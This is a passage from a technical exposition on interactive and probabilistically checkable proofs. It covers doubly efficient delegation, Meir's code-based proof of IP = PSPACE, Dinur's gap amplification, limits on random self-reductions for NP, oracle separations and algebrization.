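The theorem also shows that some optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Each possible run of the verifier reads at most q bits of the proof, so a constant number of three-variable clauses can express whether it accepts. If the claim is true, some assignment satisfies all the clauses. If it is false, at least half the runs reject, so every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. Therefore, for some constant c < 1, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies at least a fraction c of the maximum possible number of clauses. Irit Dinur later proved the PCP theorem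 in a way that replaces most of the algebra with operations on graphs.

### The honest prover's workload

Someone who has an ordinary proof of an NP claim can convert it into a probabilistically checkable one in polynomial time. Finding the ordinary proof may be hard, but converting it adds little work.

The original protocols demand much more of the prover, who has to solve #P problems even to show that a formula is unsatisfiable. Lund and colleagues asked whether a prover who only answers questions about the satisfiability of formulas could prove unsatisfiability. Such a protocol would give a checker for programs that solve NP-complete problems. A user can already confirm a "satisfiable" verdict by using the program to find an assignment, one variable at a time, but no certificate of this kind is known for an "unsatisfiable" verdict.

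In the two-prover theorem, the provers need no more than exponential time to prove answers to problems that an ordinary deterministic computation can solve in exponential time. Such a computation has only one possible history, and the provers can calculate any part of it by running the computation. Babai and colleagues use this to derive checkers for the hardest problems of this kind. A NEXP problem, however, can have many valid proofs, and both provers must describe the same one. The best method Babai and colleagues knew was for each prover to find the first valid proof in dictionary order, which takes exponential time and an oracle for NP.

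Even exponential time is too much for someone who wants to hire a computer to do a feasible calculation and prove the result is right. A probabilistically checkable proof would be short enough, but Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) explain in *Delegating Computation* that the verifier must either hold the entire proof or be sure that the prover will not change it after seeing the questions. Kilian had solved this by making the prover commit to the proof with a cryptographic hash, but that protects the verifier only against provers who cannot break the hash.

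### Proofs that are cheap for both sides

In a protocol first published in 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum returned to a single adaptive prover that could use unlimited computation to cheat. They required the honest prover to run in polynomial time and the verifier to run much faster than the computation it checks. In *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, Jin (2024) calls proofs "doubly efficient" when the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier's running time is nearly proportional to the input length.

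Simply applying Shamir's protocol to an easy problem does not achieve this. A computation with 20 bits of memory has only about a million states, so a computer can easily follow it to the end. But its quantified formula describes 20 successive halfway states of 20 bits each, so the honest prover's sums range over some 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, far more than the number of steps in the computation.

The new protocol follows the computation itself. It represents the computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications arranged in layers, where each gate takes two values from the layer below. Let W be the low-degree extension of the values in one layer, and V that of the layer above it. Then

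V(z) = Σ [ add(z, u, v)·(W(u) + W(v)) + mult(z, u, v)·W(u)·W(v) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates u and v in the lower layer. The polynomial add equals 1 if gate z adds the values of u and v, and 0 otherwise; mult does the same for multiplication. The proof starts from a claim about the output and moves down one layer at a time:

1. The prover has claimed a value for V at some point z. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about the bracket at random points u and v.
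2. The prover states W(u) and W(v). The verifier calculates add and mult itself and checks that everything fits.
3. The prover sends the polynomial that W becomes on the line through u and v. The verifier checks it against the two stated values and picks a random point on the line, which leaves one claim about W.

The third step is the Shrink operation from the proof for the permanent, with W in place of the permanent. Both rely on the fact that a low-degree polynomial remains one when restricted to a line. Without this step, the number of claims would double at every layer. At the bottom layer, W describes the input, which the verifier knows, so the verifier can calculate the last value itself.

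In a circuit with 400 layers of about a million gates each, each layer takes 40 rounds of sum-check and one message about a line if all the extensions are multilinear. The prover sends about 57,000 numbers in total for more than 400 million gates. Modulo a prime near 10¹⁸, a false result passes with probability below one in ten trillion. The prover's sums range over the circuit's actual gates, so computing them takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit.

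For a circuit of size S and depth d with an input of length n, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the honest prover runs in time polynomial in S, and the verifier runs in time n times a polynomial in d and log S. They also prove that the length of the conversation is d times a power of log S. Repeating the protocol makes the error as small as desired.

The verifier saves time only if the circuit has few layers, so that many processors working in parallel could finish the computation quickly. In a long calculation where every step depends on the one before, d is about as large as S. *Constant-round interactive proofs for delegating computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) covers long calculations that use little memory. Its honest prover also runs in polynomial time, its verifier takes nearly linear time, and the number of rounds does not grow with the input. A limit on memory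 is unavoidable with one prover, because the tree calculation that puts IP inside PSPACE shows that any problem with a fast verifier also has an algorithm that uses little memory.

The circuit must also have a short description, because the verifier has no time to read millions of gates and needs a quick way to calculate add and mult at any point. For a circuit without such a description, Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier read the whole circuit in advance and keep a short summary of it. The verifier can use the summary for only one proof, because a second proof that reused it would be unsound.

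Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler built the first working system based on this protocol, and several others followed. Kim's 2026 system for verifying database changes uses sum-check within the same layer-by-layer protocol.

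## Which properties of polynomials the proofs use, and which problems lack them

The protocols for the permanent, counting and quantified formulas all turn a claim about particular inputs into a claim about a random point of a larger field. They rely on several properties of polynomials, each at a specific step.

The polynomial must agree with the problem on the problem's own inputs, which for a formula are zeros and ones. If the prover and verifier translated "x OR y" as x + y instead of x + y − xy, the sum over the four assignments would be 4, and sum-check would confirm it even though only 3 assignments satisfy the formula.

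The polynomial must also have definite values at points other than the 0/1 assignments. Suppose the verifier could draw only 0 or 1 in each round of sum-check. A prover with a false count could put the whole error into one half of the sum and tell the truth about the other half. The verifier would pick the false half with probability 1/2 in each round, so with 100 variables it would catch the lie with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, no better than if it checked one random assignment.

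A polynomial of degree d restricted to a line has degree at most d, however many variables it has. This keeps the prover's messages short in a Shrink step and lets Lipton's procedure recover a permanent from n + 1 answers. If the degree could grow to nearly p on a line, each message would need about p numbers, and Lipton's procedure would need about p answers.

Sums of low-degree polynomials have low degree, and so do products with not too many factors. Because summing keeps the degree low, the prover can describe a total over 2⁹⁹ assignments with a short polynomial. Products translate AND and "for all", so without them there would be no general way to turn a formula into a polynomial.

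Finally, two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so checking one usually exposes a false claim. Sum-check loses this protection if the verifier skips the degree check, as in the earlier example with X¹².

Every function of n bits has a multilinear polynomial that agrees with it on zeros and ones, but computing that polynomial at a random point is difficult. Meir points out in *IP = PSPACE using Error-Correcting Codes* that arithmetization usually produces a different polynomial. The formula "x AND NOT x" becomes x(1 − x), while the multilinear polynomial for its truth table is 0. A verifier that could compute the multilinear polynomial of any truth table at a random point could recognize unsatisfiable formulas without a prover, because the value would always be 0 for an unsatisfiable formula and almost never 0 for a satisfiable one. In Meir's account, sum-check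 reduces a claim about the multilinear polynomial, which is hard to compute, to a claim about the arithmetized formula, which is easy to compute.

### Error-correcting codes instead of polynomials

An error-correcting code lengthens messages so that any two different messages end up differing in many positions. Low-degree polynomials are one such code. Meir proved IP = PSPACE with more general codes, which shows how much of the algebra the theorem needs.

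For a function P of one bit, every value of the multilinear polynomial that extends P is a weighted sum of P(0) and P(1). Each position of a codeword in any linear code for two-symbol messages also holds such a sum, but the weights need not come from a polynomial. The truth table of a formula with n variables is an n-dimensional grid with two entries along each axis. Applying the code along each axis in turn, a construction called a tensor code, gives a larger grid in which every line parallel to an axis is a codeword.

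Sum-check works with any tensor code. In each round, the prover's message is a weighted sum of codewords, which is itself a codeword because the code is linear. The verifier checks that the message is a codeword with the right total and then picks a random position. If any two codewords differ in at least a fraction δ of positions, a false claim becomes true in a given round with probability at most 1 − δ, which replaces the bound d/p for polynomials.

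Products are harder to replace. Take the code whose words are arithmetic progressions of length three. Multiplying (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 5) position by position gives (1, 6, 15), which is not an arithmetic progression. Meir instead fills a square by writing one word in every row, fills another by writing the other word in every column, and multiplies the squares:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
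| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |

Every row and column is now an arithmetic progression, and the diagonal contains the product (1, 6, 15). The same construction works for any linear code, but it allows only one multiplication. To allow more, the codewords must grow exponentially with the number of multiplications, whereas multiplying polynomials only adds their degrees.

Meir therefore rewrites the formula so that one multiplication is enough. Each occurrence of a variable becomes a separate copy, and an added condition requires all copies of the same variable to be equal. Since no variable now occurs twice in the formula, the two sides of every AND have no variables in common, so the verifier can compute their encodings separately and multiply the two numbers. The equality condition is also easy to encode, because only two assignments to a group of copies satisfy it, all zeros and all ones.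 The single multiplication then combines the rewritten formula with the equality condition.

For quantified formulas, each "for all" requires a multiplication, and the encodings allow only one. Before the next quantifier, the prover and verifier use sum-check to return to encodings that have not yet been multiplied. Shen's operator serves the same purpose by lowering the degree before another product can raise it.

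So the theorem can be proved without polynomials. The proof needs a linear code with large distances between codewords, a grid structure, a limited form of multiplication, and a way for the verifier to compute any position of the final codeword from the formula. Meir cautions that these codes may not be able to replace arithmetization in other arguments, such as some proofs of the PCP theorem. But *Local Proofs Approaching the Witness Length* also uses tensor codes, with a procedure like sum-check, to obtain shorter proofs than codes with a multiplication property had allowed.

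### Spreading errors through a graph

*The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) starts from a graph that someone claims to have properly colored with three colors. If no proper 3-coloring exists, every coloring gives the same color to both endpoints of at least one edge. But there may be only one such edge in a million, so checking one random edge would almost certainly miss it.

Dinur transforms the graph so that the smallest possible fraction of violated constraints doubles, while the graph grows only by a constant factor. For a million edges, about twenty repetitions raise the fraction from one in a million to a constant. The number of repetitions is proportional to the logarithm of the graph's size, so the final graph is only polynomially larger. Each repetition has three steps:

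1. Add edges whose constraints are always satisfied, so that a random walk quickly spreads over the whole graph. Such a graph is called an expander. This step lowers the violated fraction by a constant factor.
2. Make each vertex state a color for every vertex within t/2 steps, and turn each walk of t steps into a new edge. The new constraint checks that the statements at the two ends of the walk agree with each other and with the old constraints. This multiplies the violated fraction by about √t, until it approaches a constant.
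3. Replace each constraint with a group of simpler ones. If every vertex has ten neighbors and t = 4, one vertex may have to state 100 colors, which allows 3¹⁰⁰ combinations. This step returns to a small, fixed set of values.

The second step works because a walk of t steps through an expander is about t times as likely to cross a violated edge as a single random edge is to be violated. A cheating prover can give vertices labels that list different colors for the same vertex, so Dinur assigns each vertex the color listed for it most often in the labels of nearby vertices. This coloring must violate some of the old edges. If a walk crosses one of them near its middle, there is a constant probability that the labels at both ends of the walk list these popular colors for that edge, and then the new constraint fails. The proof counts only violations near the middle of the walk, so it gets a factor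 of √t instead of t.

The third step still needs an error-correcting code. Dinur uses the Long Code, which encodes a string of s bits by listing the value of every possible yes-or-no function on that string. The encodings of two different strings differ in exactly half their positions. The encodings are long, with 256 positions for three bits and 65,536 for four, but the code only has to encode pieces of constant size.

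Dinur's proof replaces low-degree polynomials on a huge grid with an expander and a code for small pieces. Dinur also applied the amplification to an algebraic construction by Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan. This gave proofs whose length is n times a power of log n, and the verifier reads only a constant number of their bits.

Meir's and Dinur's proofs both start from an explicitly written problem. Meir's verifier calculates positions of a codeword from a formula, and Dinur's transformation operates on a complete list of constraints. Neither proof could start from a black box that only outputs whether an entire assignment is acceptable.

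### Random points and random problems

NP problems have interactive proofs and probabilistically checkable proofs, but this does not imply that a program that is right on most instances can be made right on all of them, as it can for the permanent. The permanent's self-reduction runs the program on random instances, while the verifier in these proof systems uses randomness to check a proof about one fixed instance.

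The variables of the permanent are the entries of the matrix, so a random point is another matrix, and the program can compute its permanent. When sum-check is applied to a formula, a random point assigns field elements to the variables of that formula, so the verifier never asks about a random formula. Similarly, self-correction in a probabilistically checkable proof repairs a table that belongs to one formula, not a program that decides satisfiability.

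Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed that PSPACE-complete problems nevertheless have random self-reductions. Each quantified formula can be written as a string of n bits, and the function f is 1 for true formulas and 0 for false ones. The multilinear polynomial for f has these n bits as its variables, so Lipton's procedure can find its value at any formula from its values at random points. Each value is a sum over all 2ⁿ strings, but a computer can calculate it with polynomial memory, so questions about it can be rewritten as quantified formulas and given to the program. The distribution of each resulting formula depends only on n, though it is not uniform. "Right on most instances" refers to this distribution.

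Satisfiability has a polynomial of the same kind, but its values are sums over exponentially many satisfiability questions. No one knows how to compute such a sum from a program that only decides satisfiability.

The choice of distribution matters. It is NP-complete to decide whether a graph with n vertices contains a clique of n/2 vertices. A graph with 100 vertices whose edges are chosen by coin tosses has a clique of 50 vertices with probability below 10⁻³³⁹. Nareddy and Mishra (2025) observe in *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory* that a program that always answers "no" is therefore right on almost all graphs. A self-reduction to uniformly random graphs would turn this useless program into a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

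Random self-reductions do not always rely on low degree. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists the permanent, the discrete logarithm and certain lattice problems as having reductions from the worst case to the average case. The discrete logarithm problem is to find the exponent x, given gˣ modulo a prime. The user multiplies gˣ by gʳ for a random r, asks the program for the exponent of the product, and subtracts r. For example, to solve 2ˣ = 9 modulo 13 with r = 7, the user multiplies 9 by 2⁷ = 11 and gets 8 = 2³. Powers of 2 modulo 13 repeat every 12 exponents, so x = 3 − 7 + 12 = 8.

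| Problem | How a prover can establish the answer | How to get from most instances to all |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Expand and Shrink | Lipton's procedure |
| Truth of a quantified formula | Sum-check with degree reduction | Multilinear polynomial over all formulas of one length |
| Discrete logarithm | State the exponent | Multiply by a random power |
| Satisfiability of a formula | Show an assignment, or use sum-check to show that there is none | No known method |

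### Why a self-reduction for NP-complete problems is unlikely

Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level if an NP-complete problem had a non-adaptive random self-reduction, meaning one that fixes all its queries before receiving any answers. Their proof turns such a reduction into a short interactive proof that a formula is unsatisfiable.

Suppose a self-reduction for satisfiability asks ten questions and almost never errs when all the answers are right. The prover and verifier proceed as follows:

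1. The verifier prepares 9,000 independent runs of the reduction and sends the prover all 90,000 questions, each of which is a formula.
2. The prover says which of these formulas are satisfiable and gives a satisfying assignment for each.
3. The verifier checks the assignments, and checks that all 9,000 runs conclude that the original formula is unsatisfiable.
4. For each of the ten questions in a run, the verifier counts how often the prover answered "satisfiable", and rejects if any count is too low.

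For the last check, the verifier needs the expected number of satisfiable formulas. In a random self-reduction, the distribution of each question depends only on the length of the original formula. The expected counts are therefore the same for all formulas of that length, and the verifier can receive them in advance as a short advice string.

The prover can lie only by calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, because it cannot pass off an unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable. If the original formula is satisfiable, the prover must tell at least one such lie in almost every run to hide this. With about 9,000 lies spread over ten questions, at least one question must get about 900 of them. Suppose the expected number of satisfiable formulas for that question is 4,000, and the verifier accepts if the prover reports more than 3,400. The prover would then pass only if more than 4,300 were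 actually satisfiable, which happens with probability below three in a billion.

This would give every coNP problem an interactive proof with a constant number of messages and some advice, which implies the collapse. Sum-check also proves that formulas are unsatisfiable, but it doesn't imply the collapse because its number of rounds grows with the formula.

The argument relies on short proofs for "yes" answers, so it does not apply to PSPACE-complete problems, which are not known to have such proofs. It is also harder to apply to adaptive reductions, in which later questions depend on earlier answers. One lie can change the later questions and produce extra satisfiable formulas that hide further lies. Feigenbaum and Fortnow could control this effect only when the number of rounds is at most proportional to log n.

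The proof also fails for non-adaptive reductions if the distribution of the questions depends even slightly on the original formula. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) removes this limitation. It shows that the polynomial hierarchy still collapses to the third level if a non-adaptive reduction can solve an NP-complete problem on every input by using a program that solves some NP problem on most inputs. The reduction's questions may depend on the input in any way.

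In an earlier version of the paper, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005) outline how the proof divides the questions. Suppose the reduction sends the program ten questions and still works if the program is wrong on one input in a thousand. A question is heavy if the reduction sends it with more than 10,000 times the probability it would have under a uniformly random choice. The probabilities of all possible questions add up to at most ten, so fewer than one input in a thousand can be heavy. The reduction must still work if the program gets all of these wrong, so the verifier can treat the answer to every heavy question as "no".

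The verifier hides one of the other questions among many random instances to learn how often the answer to such questions is "yes". The prover cannot reliably tell which instance is the hidden question, and it can deny only a few "yes" answers before the total looks suspiciously low. The resulting estimate replaces the advice that Feigenbaum and Fortnow needed. The full proof also needs ways for the prover to show which questions are heavy, since the verifier cannot compute their probabilities itself.

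These theorems also affect cryptography, which needs problems that are hard for most keys. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi designed a cryptosystem that is NP-hard to break if the method must work for every key. Abraham Lempel later showed how to break it for most keys. Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem implies that no non-adaptive reduction can base the security of a one-way function on an NP-complete problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Miklós Ajtai connected the worst-case and average-case difficulty of lattice problems, but the worst-case problems in his reduction lie in both NP and coNP, so they are probably not NP-complete.

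If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, these results rule out non-adaptive reductions that use the program only through its answers. They do not prove that NP-complete problems are easy on average, or that the worst case and the average case are unconnected.

### Results outside the barrier

Nareddy and Mishra weaken the requirement rather than the reduction. They assume that the errors in a table of answers are in random places, not the most harmful ones. For satisfiability, cliques, graph coloring and several other NP-complete problems, a polynomial-time algorithm can then recover every correct answer with high probability, even if nearly half the table is wrong. The algorithm uses the symmetry of these problems. For example, renaming the variables of a formula does not change whether it is satisfiable, so the table contains many equivalent versions of each question. A method that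 worked for *every* placement of errors would be a reduction of the kind that Bogdanov and Trevisan considered, and would collapse the hierarchy.

Similar limits apply in machine learning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes a 2008 theorem that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level if certain non-adaptive reductions from an NP-hard problem to a learning problem existed. The theorem covers reductions that use the learned rules only as black boxes, and it does not rule out the hardness result in the 2025 paper.

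In 2018, Shuichi Hirahara found another way to connect average-case and worst-case difficulty, using reductions that rely on more than the program's answers. *On Nonadaptive Security Reductions of Hitting Set Generators* argues that the method inherently cannot rely on the answers alone. In 2021, Hirahara proved that if all problems in the polynomial hierarchy are easy on average, then algorithms can solve them on every input in time 2 to the power O(n/log n), which is faster than 2ⁿ but still far from polynomial.

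*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for reaching polynomial time. The condition involves two problems about the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit t. In the easier problem, an algorithm must distinguish strings that have a short program from strings that have none even if the time limit rises to a polynomial in t. In the harder problem, the limit rises only to t plus a polynomial in the string's length. The programs may use randomness and query any fixed problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

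Goldberg and colleagues prove that average-case ease for the whole hierarchy implies worst-case ease if and only if a fast algorithm for the easier problem implies one for the harder problem. Whether the second implication holds is still open. They also give an oracle relative to which the easier problem has a fast algorithm and the harder one does not, so any proof of that implication must use a non-relativizing method.

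## Why the theorems fail when the computation consults a black box

In every proof system described so far, the verifier has a written description of the problem, such as a matrix, a formula, a circuit or a list of constraints. Some computations also consult an oracle, which gives answers but does not reveal how it reaches them. In work on AI debate, the oracle stands for human judgment. The theorems become false for almost all oracles, even when the prover and the verifier can both question the oracle.

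### One hidden answer

Suppose an oracle answers each n-bit question with 0 or 1, and the prover claims that all 2ⁿ answers are 0. Deciding whether the claim is true is a coNP problem relative to the oracle, since a single answer of 1 would disprove it.

Suppose a verifier asks the oracle at most q questions and accepts the true claim with probability at least 2/3 when it talks to an honest prover. If we change the oracle's answer to 1 on a random question x, the claim becomes false, but the prover can send the same messages as before. The verifier sees no difference unless it asks x, and until then its choice of questions does not depend on x. It therefore asks x with probability at most q/2ⁿ, and accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − q/2ⁿ.

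With n = 100 and 1,000 questions, the verifier detects the change with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. To reduce its error to 1/3, it would have to ask about each possible x with probability at least 1/3. This takes at least 2ⁿ/3 questions, or about 4 × 10²⁹ here.

Longer conversations and secret coins do not help the verifier, because the argument assumes nothing about the messages. Extra provers do not help either, because they can all give the same answers as before. To deceive the verifier, a prover only has to repeat what an honest prover would have said about a slightly different oracle.

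### One oracle that defeats every verifier

So far, each verifier fails on some oracle, but every oracle might still have a verifier that happens to suit it. Fortnow and Sipser (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, ruled this out by constructing a single oracle relative to which coNP has no interactive proofs. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, extended the result to several provers. Their version uses the mirror image of the claim above, that the oracle answers 1 to every question of length n. They list all possible verifiers so that the i-th runs in time at most nⁱ, and deal with them one at a time:

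1. Choose a question length n that no earlier stage has used, with 2ⁿ greater than 2nⁱ.
2. Let the oracle answer 1 to every question of this length. If no provers can now convince the i-th verifier, leave the answers alone, because the verifier is failing to accept a true claim.
3. Otherwise, find a question that the verifier asks for fewer than half of its coin sequences. There must be one, because the verifier has time for at most nⁱ questions in a run. Change the answer to 0. The claim is now false, but for more than half of the coin sequences the conversation goes exactly as before.
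4. Settle the answers to all other questions that this verifier could ask, so that later stages cannot undo the result.

If the verifier's time limit is n¹⁰, any unused length of at least 61 bits works. The list includes every verifier, so each one gives the wrong result at some length. Since NEXP contains coNP relative to any oracle, MIP = NEXP also fails relative to this one.

One inclusion in each theorem still holds with an oracle. The calculation that puts IP inside PSPACE runs the verifier on every possible conversation, and it can pass the verifier's questions on to the oracle. MIP likewise remains inside NEXP. Only the reverse inclusions, which require a prover to convince the verifier, can fail.

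IP = PSPACE still holds relative to some other oracles, such as one that solves a PSPACE-complete problem. In 1984 John Hopcroft wrote that nobody had solved a problem whose answer was yes relative to some oracles and no relative to others, and that people took this as a sign that such problems were beyond current mathematics. Babai called the oracle results an "emotional barrier". Lund and colleagues knew of no theorem before theirs that failed relative to an already published oracle.

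### Random oracles

The Fortnow–Sipser oracle was designed to make verifiers fail, but the separation also holds for a random oracle, which settles each answer by an independent coin toss. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved that IP differs from PSPACE relative to a random oracle with probability one. Because IP = PSPACE without an oracle, this refuted Charles Bennett and John Gill's 1981 conjecture that whatever is true relative to almost all random oracles is also true without one.

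A random oracle practically never gives the same answer to all long questions, so Chang and his coauthors needed a different problem. They chose deciding whether the number of n-bit questions with the answer 1 is odd. A computer with polynomial memory can solve this by asking every question in turn and using a single bit to track whether the count so far is odd. Changing any one answer reverses the result, so they pair each oracle with another that differs only at a question the verifier rarely asks. If a prover can convince the verifier when the count is odd, the same messages will convince it too often when the count is even, so the verifier must be wrong about one oracle in nearly every pair.

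After allowing for exceptions, a verifier is right for at most two-thirds of oracles at any sufficiently long length. Each further length, if spaced far enough from the others, multiplies this bound by 2/3. After fifty lengths, the chance that the verifier has been right every time is below two in a billion, and over all lengths it is zero. The possible verifiers can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …, so the chance that any of them works is also zero.

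The same holds for coNP, though the proof uses a more delicate problem. For n = 100, take 2⁵⁰ separate blocks of fifty questions and ask whether every block contains at least one 0. About 37% of random oracles have no block of all 1s, and about 37% have exactly one. Filling one block with 1s turns an oracle with no such block into an oracle with one, and the verifier would notice only if it looked in that block, out of about 10¹⁵. Chang and colleagues also state that MIP differs from NEXP for almost all oracles.

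They then found that a small change in the definition of IP makes the effect disappear. If the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, however small the difference, the resulting class equals PSPACE relative to *every* oracle. In the protocol for this class, the prover states what the computer's memory contains halfway through a computation, and the verifier tosses a coin to choose which half to examine. The two repeat this until only one step remains, which the verifier checks itself, querying the oracle if necessary. If a claim is false, at least one of its halves is false, so after 100 halvings the verifier catches the lie with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

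A verifier with an arbitrary oracle can still detect lies, but only with a probability too small to be useful. Low-degree polynomials would raise that probability to nearly 1, but an arbitrary oracle has no such polynomial that the verifier can use.

In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow argues that nobody should have believed Bennett and Gill's conjecture. A random oracle contains a huge amount of information that ordinary computation lacks, and one can design problems to exploit it.

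### The PCP theorem

Fortnow shows that the PCP theorem fails as well. His example is the claim that the oracle answers 1 to at least one n-bit question. This claim has an easy ordinary proof, which is the question itself, but it is hard to check while reading only a small part of a written proof.

Suppose the verifier reads ten bits of the proof and asks the oracle 1,000 questions. Once its coin tosses are fixed, it can follow at most 2¹⁰ different paths, depending on those ten bits, so across all possible proofs it can ask only about a million different questions. If x is the only question with the answer 1 and its position is random, the probability that x is among that million is below 10⁻²⁴. A proof that convinces the verifier will therefore almost always still convince it after the answer to x changes to 0, even though the claim is then false.

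The error-correcting codes behind the PCP theorem can spread the address of x over a long proof, but the verifier must still recover nearly all of the address before it can query the oracle about x. Fortnow constructs an oracle relative to which, for every k, some NP problem has no proofs that a verifier can check by reading nᵏ bits. This holds even if the verifier may toss polynomially many coins, rather than the logarithmic number in the PCP theorem.

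### The step that breaks

Sum-check can begin normally with an oracle, but it fails at the verifier's final check. Let A(b) be the oracle's answer to an n-bit question b, and suppose the prover claims that the sum of A(b) over all b is 0. After n rounds, the verifier must compare the prover's last value with A(r₁, …, rₙ), where r₁, …, rₙ are the random field elements it has drawn. But the oracle accepts only bits, so A has no value at a point such as (5, 3).

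Aaronson and Wigderson point out in *Algebrization* that the verifier uses its description of the formula only in this last comparison. If the formula also contains oracle queries, its ANDs, ORs and NOTs still turn into polynomials, and the verifier lacks only the oracle's answers at the random point.

The verifier cannot supply the missing value itself. A multilinear polynomial M agrees with the oracle on bits, but its value at (r₁, …, rₙ) is a weighted sum of all 2ⁿ answers. Unless some rᵢ is 0 or 1, every weight is nonzero, so the verifier would have to ask all 2ⁿ questions to compute the sum.

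Lund and colleagues offer an explanation of why their original proof, which uses the permanent, fails relative to an oracle. The interactive proof for the permanent still works, because neither the prover nor the verifier needs to query the oracle. Toda's theorem also holds relative to every oracle. But the permanent of a matrix does not depend on the oracle, so the permanent is not #P-complete relative to a sufficiently complex one. Valiant's theorem converts a written formula into a matrix, and a black box provides no formula to convert.

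### Repairing the proof with a low-degree extension

Now suppose the verifier can also ask for the value of M at any point of the field. Take an oracle with two-bit questions that answers 1 only to (1, 0), so that M(x, y) = x(1 − y). Working modulo 13, the prover claims that the oracle never answers 1. It repeats the strategy that worked before, sending the zero polynomial in both rounds as if every answer were 0.

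These messages pass the checks. If the verifier draws 5 and 3, it asks for M(5, 3), which is 5·(−2) = −10, or 3 modulo 13. The prover's value is 0, so the verifier rejects. The verifier would have accepted only if the first random number had been 0 or the second had been 1, which has probability 25/169.

For n-bit questions, sum-check verifies the number of 1s among the oracle's answers with a single query to M, and the verifier accepts a false count with probability at most n/p. If n = 100, p must be larger than 2¹⁰⁰ to determine the exact count, so this probability is below 8 × 10⁻²⁹. With 1,000 queries to the original oracle, the verifier's probability of catching a lie was only about 8 × 10⁻²⁸.

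A multilinear extension lets the verifier count the 1s without a prover. The count is 2ⁿ times the value of M at the point whose coordinates are all 1/2. Modulo 13, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 7, so in the example this point is (7, 7). There M equals 7·(−6) = −42, which is 10 modulo 13. Multiplying by 2² gives 40, which is 1 modulo 13, the correct count. Aaronson and Wigderson credit this observation to Ali Juma, Valentine Kabanets, Charles Rackoff and Amir Shpilka.

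The prover becomes necessary if the extension can have degree 2 in each variable. Suppose an algorithm working alone queries the extension at 1,000 field points and receives 0 every time. Aaronson and Wigderson show that, for n = 100, the black box could still answer 1 to a single original question, which could be nearly any of the 2¹⁰⁰. A multilinear polynomial has 2¹⁰⁰ free values, one for each original question, and the answers impose only 1,000 linear conditions on them. So some multilinear polynomial m is 0 at all 1,000 points and equals 1 on all but at most 1,000 of the original questions.

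For any zero-one input w where m equals 1, we can multiply m by the multilinear polynomial that is 1 at w and 0 at every other zero-one input. The product has degree at most 2 in each variable and is 0 at every point the algorithm queried, yet it extends an oracle that answers 1 to w. Aaronson and Wigderson prove a similar bound for randomized algorithms. With a prover, a verifier can use sum-check on these extensions, making one query and erring with probability at most 2n/p.

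### Algebrization

Aaronson and Wigderson turned this repair into a general definition. An inclusion of one complexity class in another *algebrizes* if it still holds when the smaller class gets any oracle and the larger class gets any low-degree extension of that oracle. They showed that IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP algebrize. In the protocol for NEXP, the verifier needs the oracle's extension only to evaluate the polynomial for the clauses.

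The definition gives the extension to only one of the two classes, because nobody knew how to prove the theorems when both have it. A PSPACE computation with access to the extension could query its value at some point and then use, say, the seventh binary digit. Extracting a digit is not a low-degree operation, so the verifier would again be unable to check the computation.

Fortnow had earlier avoided this problem with a special kind of oracle. It contains a set of answers, the binary digits of their multilinear extension, the digits of the extension of those digits, and so on without end. IP = PSPACE holds when both sides have access to the same oracle of this kind. The initial set of answers can be anything, so the oracle can be as complicated as one likes, provided it has this algebraic form. *Affine Relativization* later reformulated algebrization in terms of oracles made by applying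 a particular error-correcting code to a list of answers. Every statement that Aaronson and Wigderson found to algebrize holds relative to all such oracles.

Aaronson and Wigderson mainly wanted to find the limits of arithmetization. If the oracle is a PSPACE-complete problem, a computer with polynomial memory can also compute its multilinear extension, so P, NP and PSPACE are all equal relative to this pair. With other oracles, NP is not contained in P even when the P algorithm has the extension, because the algorithm can miss a single 1, as described above. Any proof that settles P versus NP must therefore use a technique that does not algebrize.

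They trace the limit to how little information arithmetization uses about the formula. Once the formula has become a polynomial, the proof requires only that the polynomial has low degree and that the verifier can evaluate it at a random point. This makes the method too weak to settle P versus NP, but it also means that an interactive proof can work with a black box of any complexity if the box comes with a low-degree extension.

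### Local checkability

Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani proposed a different explanation in 1992. An ordinary computer changes only a few symbols of its memory at each step, so anyone with a complete record of a computation can check it in small pieces. If every piece is right, the whole record is right. Arora and his coauthors call this property local checkability. In the formal version that Fortnow describes, checking a piece takes time proportional to log n.

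A step that consults an oracle lacks this property, because the answer can depend on every bit of a long question. A checker with time for twenty operations cannot copy out a 100-bit question, so it cannot confirm the recorded answer. On this view, the theorem that satisfiability is NP-complete already fails when computations can consult an oracle, before the argument introduces any polynomials.

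Fortnow objects that this checker fails only because it has no time to write out its questions to the oracle. If it can instead point to where a question begins and ends in the record and have the oracle read it there, then a checker with logarithmic time can check NP computations relative to every oracle. Since IP = PSPACE still fails relative to most oracles, Fortnow concludes that the missing ingredient is algebra.

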